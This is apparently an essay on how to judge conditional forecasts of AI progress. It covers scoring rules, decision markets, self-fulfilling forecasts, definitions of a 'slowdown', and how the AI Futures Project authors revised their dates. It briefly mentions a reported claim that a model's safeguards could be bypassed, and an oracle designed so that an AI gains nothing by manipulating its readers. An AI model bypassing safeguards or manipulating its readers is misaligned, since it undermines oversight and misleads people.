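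The economists' answers show the same averaging in real forecasts. On average they gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts for annual growth over the five years to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 2.47%, close to their median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. The match didn't have to be this close, because the probabilities are means and the growth rates are medians. But the researchers had checked each person's answers and asked people whose answers conflicted to revise them.

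If AI progress turns out to be rapid and growth is 3.3%, the economists' conditional forecast will be exactly right and their unconditional forecast will be 0.8 percentage points too low. They will also get a log score of −1.97 for giving the rapid scenario only 14%. All three results are fair, and quoting only one could make the economists look much better or worse than they were.

### Rare conditions and vague ones

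If a condition has a 5% chance of holding, a judge can score only about one in twenty such forecasts, so careless claims about unlikely worlds carry only a small expected penalty. Someone who believes 30% but says 90% adds 0.36 to their expected Brier penalty if the condition is certain to hold, but only 0.018 if it has a 5% chance. An honest forecast still has the lowest expected penalty, but the incentive is weak, and traders may not want to tie up their money in a bet that will probably be called off.

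Asking about every branch, as Metaculus does, helps because one forecast then nearly always counts. Scoring the probability of the condition itself also helps, because that forecast counts whatever happens. The blog post *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) similarly proposes replacing called-off bets with one market on every combination of condition and outcome. But no scoring method can test a forecast about a world that never came about. If nobody slows AI down, we will learn little about whether A and B were right to say 20% for the slowdown case.

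Vague conditions cause more trouble, because people can argue about whether they held. Metaculus calls a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed. It doesn't score either kind. The failed assumption may be unstated, for example that a data source will keep using the same method. Annulment is mainly for questions whose wording no longer gives an answer. A recession that makes a milestone less likely wouldn't normally justify it, because people can still check whether the milestone was reached.

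Metaculus compares a question's wording to a legal contract. If two careful forecasters reasonably read a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. A forecast's condition can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, "if governments pause large training runs" doesn't specify whether a four-month pause by one government counts. If that happens, someone has to decide whether the condition was met, ideally without knowing whether the predicted milestone was reached.

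Karger and colleagues dealt with partly met conditions by asking which of three scenarios a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match in 2030, so one scenario will always apply. But each scenario combined many abilities, from writing software to unloading dishwashers. AI might reach the rapid level in software but the slow level in robotics, and two economists forecasting for the rapid scenario might have imagined different mixtures. The researchers acknowledge this problem but think it was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

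### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

"70% if there is no slowdown" is the probability of an outcome given that we observe no slowdown. People often misread it as a claim about what a slowdown would do. Dynomight points out that what we should expect if we observe a condition may differ from what would happen if we brought it about. An earlier forum post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, uses an imagined presidential election to show how a society that relied on conditional markets could choose wrongly as a result.

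Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the government is more likely to restrict training runs if progress is fast.

| | Chance of restrictions | Chance of milestone with restrictions | Chance of milestone without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Progress is slow | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Restrictions make the milestone less likely in both rows. But they are also a sign that progress is fast, so the chance of the milestone is 61% if the government imposes them and 42% if it doesn't. This difference doesn't mean that restrictions speed up AI. An honest forecaster should report both numbers, and a judge should score them without adjustment.

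In Karger and colleagues' estimate of job losses, the economists expected 59.2% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, a gap of roughly 10 million people. The researchers warn that the two worlds probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of AI.

The distinction matters most when someone uses conditional forecasts to make a decision. The economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which people bet on what would follow from each option. The decision-maker chooses the option with the best forecast, and the market cancels the bets on the others. Because the forecasts affect which condition comes true, the earlier argument for honesty no longer works.

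*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates the problem with the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the number for B but believes A's should be 70%. The market pays people for improving its forecasts, but if the expert is honest, the manager will hire B, and the forecast the expert improved, the one for A, will be void. The expert can do better by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's number below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert collects the reward for improving A's forecast. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, because nobody finds out how B would have done.

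Chen and colleagues proved that honest forecasting is always the uniquely best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. The manager has to choose partly at random, and the market has to divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If the manager will hire the favourite with 95% probability and the other developer with 5%, the market multiplies scores for the favourite by about 1.05 and scores for the other by 20. The probabilities then cancel out:

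Expected score = sum over options of (chance of option) × (score ÷ chance of option) = sum of the scores for all options

The expert's expected score no longer depends on which developer is the favourite. With log scores, correcting A's number from 60% to 70% raises the score by 0.022 on average. Under the original rule, an expert could have gained that 0.022 only by lying about B. Under the new rule, an honest expert gains it too, and lowering B's number to 65% reduces the score by 0.054 on average, so lying leads to a loss.

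Random decisions also help with the causal problem. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, Hanson notes that markets can use prices conditional on the decision being made at random. If a coin toss determines whether the government restricts training runs, the restrictions are no longer a sign that progress is fast.

In practice, few people would keep their word. As Chen and colleagues admit, a manager who knows which developer is faster won't want to hire the slower one for the sake of the market. Lowering the probability of hiring the slower developer also raises the market's maximum possible payout, without limit as that probability approaches zero. The rule may matter less in practice than in theory, though. In simulations from *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), software agents quickly learned to report accurately when decisions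 were partly random. When decisions weren't random, the agents manipulated the market, but the resulting decisions were often surprisingly good.

This problem doesn't affect most forecasts about AI. Someone who answers a survey has almost no influence on whether AI development slows down, so ordinary annulment works. The problem would arise if a regulator promised to consult a small group of forecasters before deciding whether to restrict training runs.

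### Writing conditions that someone can judge later

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding good conditions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with very good forecasting records. The interviewers asked for events that would change each person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Linking these events, causally or not, gives a tree in which each branch shows how much more or less likely the final outcome is if an event happens.

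Interviewees had to consider each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. This rules out most conditions that would never be met and so would leave nothing to score. The researchers then turned vague worries into questions with thresholds. For example, the worry that AI systems might take administrative power away from people became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A judge might find that hard to investigate, but would know what to look for.

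They also measured how informative each question was. They asked how far a person's estimate of the chance of extinction would move if the event happened and if it didn't, and weighted each answer by how likely that outcome was. An event that would move the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The exact ratio is uncertain because only eight superforecasters supplied the estimates, and some spent under a minute per question. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now pairs four of the events with the extinction question. Those pairs could take until 2100 to resolve, but the researchers suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

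Conditions can also be numbers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They assume that if computing power grows half as fast, the logarithm of task length will also grow half as fast. If OpenAI's computing power keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, in their model AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. If computing power instead follows the company's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI reaches that rate in 2033. The slowdown delays an 80% success rate by seven years.

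This makes partly met conditions much easier to handle, because their online tool gives a forecast for any path computing power might take, including paths between the two. The judge still needs an agreed source for the computing power figures. Whitfill and colleagues had to estimate OpenAI's past computing power from spending data and guesses about which chips it used. Their dates are also single best estimates, so a judge can say how many years out they were but can't give them a log score.

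The forecast's second condition is that there is no "software-only singularity", meaning that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement without needing more computing power. This is harder to check, because if AI can first do month-long tasks in 2027, a defender of the model could cite that early date as evidence that such a speed-up must have begun. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, has a similar problem. Its dates are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", and developers could nearly always have gone a little faster.

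A and B would also need to define "slowdown". They could define it as computing power for the largest training runs growing less than twofold a year, on average, from 2027 to 2029. They would name the organisation whose estimates count, and say what happens if it stops publishing them. Each would then give a probability for the slowdown, a probability for the milestone if the slowdown happens, and another if it doesn't. In 2030, someone who had seen only the figures on computing power could decide which of the two milestone forecasts to score.

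## What if policy, or the forecast itself, changed the outcome?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An SAR is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then employ the best human researchers in the world. The same text argues for the kind of slowdown that its forecast excludes, calling it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced models, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

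Forecasters can honestly predict an outcome and also advise people on how to avoid it. A doctor can tell a smoker that he will probably have a heart attack if he keeps smoking, and also tell him to stop. But if developers take the forecasters' advice, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

The condition is also fairly new. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August, admits in an appendix that the forecasters had been unclear about it. Their supporting documents implied that their dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them were assuming no such delays. A slowdown therefore can't excuse their earlier forecasts, because nobody can say whether those forecasts already allowed for one.

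The November wording is easier to judge than August's "as fast as is technically feasible", because a trivial delay no longer violates the condition. A judge in 2028 will still have to decide what "substantial" and "deliberate" mean, and whose slowdown counts.

If there is a slowdown, the judge should void the forecast whether or not an SAR arrives in 2027, because hits and misses need the same treatment here too. This is awkward when an SAR does arrive, because if a slowdown can only cause delay, the SAR would also have arrived by then without one, which is a reason to count the forecast as a hit.

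### What counts as a slowdown?

Some events of 2026 came before the November forecast, so they can't violate its condition, but they are still useful for testing a definition.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days offline.

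The order mainly slowed customers, including companies that wanted the models for finding security flaws. A consultant quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* expected "some frustration that we seem to have slowed this down". The order probably slowed AI research much less. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a ban on access, not on training, and the company's other models stayed available. But the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, who could not use its best models until the government's late-June letter, described in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The company may have lost some research time as a result, though at most about two weeks.

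Whether the delay was deliberate depends on what "deliberate" means. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to be able to bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. So the government meant to hold back the models, but its reason was security rather than a wish to delay superhuman AI. It seems best to call a slowdown deliberate if somebody chose the restriction, whatever their reason, because otherwise the judge has to guess at officials' motives. A slowdown caused by an earthquake at a chip factory wouldn't count, and a forecast that failed because of it would be an ordinary miss.

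The US rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, nine days after the forecast. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This could slow those companies substantially. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. The rule would be a good reason to void a forecast about Chinese AI, but not this one, because it doesn't restrict American developers' own training, and they are the most likely to build the first SAR.

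The labs' own proposals are harder to assess. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In early December these were still proposals, so they hadn't slowed anyone.

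Even if the labs agreed, the limits might not slow AI progress. In his reply, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that limits on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity doesn't capture. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his example of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which are nearly equal at predicting text but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A judge who looked only at perplexity could declare a slowdown while AI kept improving quickly.

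The Rupture Brief also reports that Altman and Brockman said OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The pause is much closer to what the condition describes, but it was one company's decision. If one company paused in 2027, the judge would need to know how long the pause lasted and whether that company was in the lead.

One workable definition is to count the weeks in which a government order, or a pause announced at the time, stopped the leading developer from training its best models or using them for research. A limit that halved its training for ten weeks would count as five. The condition would fail if the total for 2027 reached, say, thirteen weeks, a quarter of the year. This threshold is arbitrary, but someone could apply it without knowing whether an SAR had arrived. Pauses count only if announced at the time, because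 a company could otherwise describe a failed training run as caution. By this definition, the June order would count as two weeks at most, and the chip rule as none.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money at once. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become steadily poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so helped to stop that happening.

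The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people respond to them. But *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that forecasters who know how people will respond can sometimes allow for the response and publish a forecast that is still correct.

Suppose that an SAR has an 80% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that governments slow development more when the published probability is higher. If the published probability is q, the real chance becomes 0.8 − 0.6q.

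| Published forecast | Real chance once governments respond |
|---|---|
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |

If publishing a forecast of q makes the real chance 0.8 − 0.6q, the forecast is correct only when q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which gives 50%. A correct forecast also exists when the relationship isn't a straight line, as long as the real chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The real chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

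Without the assumption that there are no jumps, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose governments ban large training runs as soon as the published probability reaches 50%, and a ban cuts the real chance of the predicted event from 80% to 10%. Then no published forecast can be correct, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of an economy, where a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

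Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can stay calibrated despite such jumps by randomising. In the example, they could publish a forecast just under 50% four times out of seven and exactly 50% the other three times. Over many similar cases the event would happen half the time, so the forecasts would look calibrated. But they would be almost useless, because every forecast would be about 50% while the real chance was always either 80% or 10%. Perdomo shows that, more generally, forecasts can pass strict tests of calibration but explain none of the variation in what happens.

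The modern theory comes from machine learning, where people routinely act on predictions. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the world that results from acting on it. The 50% forecast above is performatively stable.

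Perdomo and colleagues also studied what happens when a forecaster keeps updating to match the latest results. In the example, someone who starts at 80% would move to 32%, then 61%, then 44%, and gradually settle at 50%. They proved that such updating converges if the response to the prediction is mild enough and the scoring method is suitable. If the 0.6 in the example were greater than 1, the forecasts would swing further from the stable value each time until they hit 0% or 100%.

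The first SAR can arrive only once, so nobody can learn by trial and error how governments will react to forecasts of it. That is a good reason to forecast what happens without a slowdown, as the AI Futures Project does, because it then doesn't have to predict that reaction.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can also stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding honesty. Suppose optimistic forecasts attract investment, so that a forecast of q makes the real chance of a milestone 0.3 + 0.5q. The stable forecast is 60%, because it produces a real chance of 60%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the real chance to only 80%, so it is wrong, yet its expected penalty is lower, at 0.20. As a comment on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains, a forecaster can gain by making the outcome more predictable as well as by being accurate.

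It is unclear how strongly governments respond to AI forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read it, and by July 2026 the same group was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. But the fact that Vance read the forecast doesn't show that the government acted on it. The June order followed a report about bypassing safeguards, and neither Anthropic's account nor the official's mentions forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive.

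### Judging a forecast that people acted on

The simplest approach is to score only the forecast that assumes no slowdown, and to leave it unscored if one happens. This would settle some disagreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that dates will move later if labs or governments limit the pace. If they don't and no SAR arrives in 2027, he will score better than forecasters who thought it likely.

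A conditional forecast, like a decision market, may affect whether its condition is met. Suppose a forecaster believes an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving if there is no slowdown, and she is scored only if there is none. If she says 60%, there is an 80% chance that nobody slows AI down, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19. If she says 90%, the alarm cuts the chance of no slowdown to 50%, and her expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17. Exaggerating lowers her expected penalty because it makes her less likely to be scored.

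A partial remedy is to stop treating a void forecast as if it were perfect. The judge can subtract 0.25, the penalty for always saying 50%, from the score of every forecast that counts. The forecaster's expected score is then −0.01 if she is honest and +0.04 if she exaggerates. Lower is still better, so she now does better by being honest. This doesn't work for every set of numbers, and it doesn't help if she cares more about causing a slowdown than about her score.

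A judge can also compare developers the policy affected with those it didn't. If Chinese developers' releases became less frequent after the chip rule while American ones didn't, the rule would be a plausible cause. Because American developers were already ahead, the judge should compare how much each group's pace changed. But developers learn from one another, so slowing some may slow the rest, or their rivals may speed up to take advantage. The June order didn't last long enough for this comparison to reveal much. If the international agreement that Lifland and colleagues want worked, it would leave no unaffected group of leading developers to compare.

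A judge could instead compare periods by extending the trend from before the slowdown. Extending a steady trend would be unfair to a forecast of accelerating progress, because it assumes the predicted acceleration wouldn't have happened. Extending an accelerating trend has the opposite problem, since it assumes the forecaster was right.

In theory, the cleanest solution is to score forecasts that nobody saw. Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI safety, designed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions but sometimes has its answer hidden from everyone. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), an automated system later compares the hidden answers with what happened and rewards the AI only for their accuracy. The AI therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

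Human forecasters could do something similar by giving sealed forecasts to a third party, who would choose at random which to publish and score only the rest. In the earlier example, the right sealed forecast would be 80% and the right public one 50%. Both would be honest, because the first is for the case where the forecast stays sealed and the second is for the case where it is published.

But a sealed forecast can't warn anyone. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)* notes that we want predictions about future risks to be self-defeating. There are also too few major AI milestones to keep forecasts about many of them secret, and sealing one forecast doesn't stop governments from reacting to everyone else's. If they impose a slowdown in response, or for any other reason, the judge still has to decide whether the sealed forecast's condition held.

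Under any of these methods, a forecaster can still claim that a prediction failed because people heeded it. If there is no SAR by 2028, people who predicted one may say that their warnings made developers more careful. Sometimes that will be true, but someone whose forecast was simply wrong could say the same. Anyone making this claim should be able to name a restriction, show that the people who imposed it were responding to the warning, and estimate how long it delayed development. A three-month halt to all development could explain an SAR arriving in March 2028 instead of December 2027, but not one arriving in 2030.

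## Does the first forecast count, the last, or the average over time?

People who follow a question for years usually change their forecasts, so a judge has to decide which ones to score. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has at different times held median dates for AGI ranging from 2027 to about 2070, and his record will look good or bad depending on which one we use.

### Four scores for one forecaster

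A first score uses the first forecast that someone made public. It rewards foresight, meaning being right before most of the evidence is in. A spot score uses the forecast standing at one chosen moment, the same for everybody, and rewards good judgement of the evidence available then. A final score uses the last forecast before the question resolves, so it mostly rewards late knowledge. A time-averaged score weights each forecast by how long it stood, which rewards foresight and prompt updating together:

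Time-averaged score = (S₁ × t₁ + S₂ × t₂ + …) ÷ T

Here S₁ is the score of the first forecast, t₁ is how long it stood, and T is the length of the whole question.

Metaculus illustrates this with a yes-or-no question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. Its "baseline" score is a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
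|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% (unchanged) | 80% | |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

This forecaster's first score is −32, the final score is +68, and the time-averaged score is +27. The average counts day 1 as zero, although the forecaster hadn't made a forecast yet. If the average began with each person's first forecast, this forecaster would get +33, and someone who waited until day 5 to forecast 80% would get +68. Under Metaculus's rule, the person who waited gets only +14.

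Many studies of forecasting have averaged each person's score only from the day of their first forecast. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that this rewards people for waiting until the question gets easier. Some researchers fill in the earlier days with the group's average forecast, but waiting can still help a person's score, because the group's forecasts usually improve too.

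The choice of score matters more over ten years than over five days. Suppose a question asks in January 2020 whether something will happen before 2030, and it happens at the end of 2026. Forecaster A says 20% for the first three years and 90% after that. Forecaster B says 60% throughout. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.64 | 0.16 |
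| Spot score in January 2021 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Final forecast | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average up to the event | 0.28 | 0.16 |

B had more foresight, and A learned more from the evidence. A also took a risk by moving to 90%. If nothing had happened by 2030 and neither had changed their forecast again, A's final score would have been 0.81 and B's 0.36.

Schuler and colleagues would give more weight to the later years. They argue that a late error is worse than an early one because forecasting gets easier as information accumulates, and that someone who starts right and ends wrong was probably lucky at first. If the weights rise steadily from 1 in the first year to 7 in the seventh, A's average becomes 0.15 and A narrowly beats B.

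They tested several scoring rules on 414,168 scores from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and recommend steadily rising weights partly because these gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did. That evidence is a little circular, since earlier researchers had identified the superforecasters by their Brier scores. The harm an error does is also distinct from how blameworthy it is. A government planning power stations in 2020 needed a good forecast that year, and A's excellent one in 2026 would have come too late.

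The choice of which forecast to score can also change how accurate a whole community looks. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, Metaculus's track-record page by default scored the forecast standing when each question resolved, which gave the community a mean Brier score of about 0.09. Averaged over the whole time the questions were open, the score was about 0.13. The time-averaged score is a better guide for someone who consults the site on an ordinary day, and on AI questions it was close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Neither score is much of a guide to long-range accuracy, because only eight resolved questions had been open long enough to score forecasts made five years ahead.

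It also takes longer to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the standard method as recruiting thousands of forecasters, asking them at least 100 questions that resolve within about nine months, and picking the top 2%. They note that this doesn't work for questions that take many years. In *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) report that an alternative they call full accuracy scoring identifies skilled forecasters sooner.

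### When a question resolves early

A's average of 0.28 covers only the seven years before the event. Stopping the average at the event is a reasonable way to describe what happened, but it would be a bad rule to announce in advance.

If the average covered only the days before a question resolved, forecasters could exploit it. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. Early forecasts would get extra weight whenever the answer was Yes, so forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later.

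The distortion can be large. Suppose an event has a 6.7% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened already, which comes to 50% over ten years. An honest forecaster says 50% in the first year. That forecast's score makes up the whole average if the event happens at the end of the year, but only a tenth of it if the event doesn't happen within the ten years. Under the Brier score, the forecaster therefore gets the best expected average by reporting 77% in the first year and 67% in the second, although the honest forecast has fallen to 46% by then.

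Metaculus therefore always divides by the scheduled length of the question and counts the days after an early resolution as zero, which it calls "score truncation". Each day then has the same weight whenever the question resolves, so forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who says 90% on a ten-year question and sees the event happen after one year gets a baseline score of only +8, which may seem harsh. But a forecaster who wrongly says 90% for one year and then corrects it is also penalized for only that year.

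If we divide by the full ten years, A's Brier score is 0.20 and B's is 0.11, so B still wins. Both scores look better than before only because the remaining years count as zero, which is a perfect Brier score. They are therefore useful for comparing people who answered the same question and misleading for anything else. Most questions about AI milestones can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline, so anyone averaging scores on them needs to deal with this problem.

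### What sensible revisions look like

Besides scoring forecasts for accuracy, we can check whether the forecaster revised them sensibly. A rational forecaster doesn't expect her probability to rise or fall on average. If she says 40% today but expects to be at 50% next month, she already has a reason to say 50% today.

Calibration limits how often a forecaster should make large revisions. If she gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. If she later raises some of them to 50%, about half of those should happen, so she should reach 50% for at most about 20 of the 100. More generally, a forecaster who starts at probability p should reach a higher probability y at most p/y of the time.

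In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test based on the same idea. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. Call today's probability p₀ and tomorrow's p₁, and write E for the average over everything that might happen in between. Because the average of p₁ is p₀, the expected squared change is:

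E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

The expected fall in uncertainty comes to the same thing:

p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80% and back twice has a movement of 0.36 but ends exactly as uncertain as she started. If she does this on many questions, she is overreacting to news that doesn't mean much. Too little movement suggests that she is clinging to old views.

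The test shows little when applied to a single question. A started at 20%, where uncertainty is 0.16, so A's movement by the time the question resolved should have averaged 0.16. It was 0.50, about three times as much, mainly because something happened that A had thought unlikely. Without any revisions, the movement would have been 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't, which also average 0.16 when weighted by A's 20% and 80%.

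Median dates are harder to test than probabilities because they can drift even when the forecaster's view hasn't changed. Someone who always thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year has a median about 6.6 years away. Each year that AGI doesn't arrive, the median date becomes a year later, and critics may accuse the forecaster of changing the forecast to avoid being wrong.

### The AI Futures authors' changing dates

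Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have kept unusually good records of their changes of mind. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists their median dates for AGI, mostly with sources and often with reasons. This table gives some of those dates.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
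| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The list's early entries are rough. Its dates of 2070 and 2050 for Kokotajlo are guesses at what his median would have been, based on the 30% and later 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 forecast was about a "point of no return", and another was about the automation of remote jobs. By 2026, both men were using "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

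A change of mind can also look bigger than it was when it is measured in dates. Between 2018 and November 2020, Kokotajlo's median moved forty years, while his probability of AGI by 2040 rose from 30% to perhaps 70%. By the rule above, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has up to a 43% chance of reaching 70%, so the revision was big but not absurd.

From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier every time it changed: to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. The passage of time alone would have pushed it later. This pattern suggests that he was reacting too slowly, and that he might have noticed it and made a larger change sooner. His notes partly support this. In 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI were biased towards them, and in 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. He also says he moved his date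 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. That could be a good reason if they knew something he didn't, but it could also be conformity.

Five changes are limited evidence. The same few years of fast progress prompted most of them, so they are hardly independent, and many other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same direction.

During 2025 both men moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo said the main thing that convinced him was an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and a colleague had developed, and Lifland was correcting their model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave AGI in this sense a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts Kokotajlo's forecast roughly back where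 it was at the start of 2025.

The movement test is designed to catch forecasts that go one way and then back. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of AGI before 2028 went from 50% to 20% and back to 50%. The movement would be 0.18, but his uncertainty would be no lower than when he started. A rational forecaster at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25 by the time the question resolves, and this one reversal would account for most of that. It would count slightly against him, though a rational person could do it once. If he did it on question after question, we should worry.

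The 2026 forecasts for one narrower milestone, the "automated coder" (AC), are easier to compare because its definition barely changed. The authors define an AC as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each author's first two dates come from the April update, and the third comes from the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

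| Median date for an AC | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Some of the April change came from straightforward news. The authors had relied on a measure of how long a software task AI can complete, and new models were improving on it faster than expected, so they shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Another reason is harder to check. Kokotajlo had thought that an AC would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because a new Claude model impressed him. He may have been right, but an outsider can't easily tell how much one impressive model should change such a number.

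In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three different ways of estimating the date of an AC gave nearly the same answer. This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because he had chosen the settings for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says that the authors might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

### A surprise the model gave less than 4%

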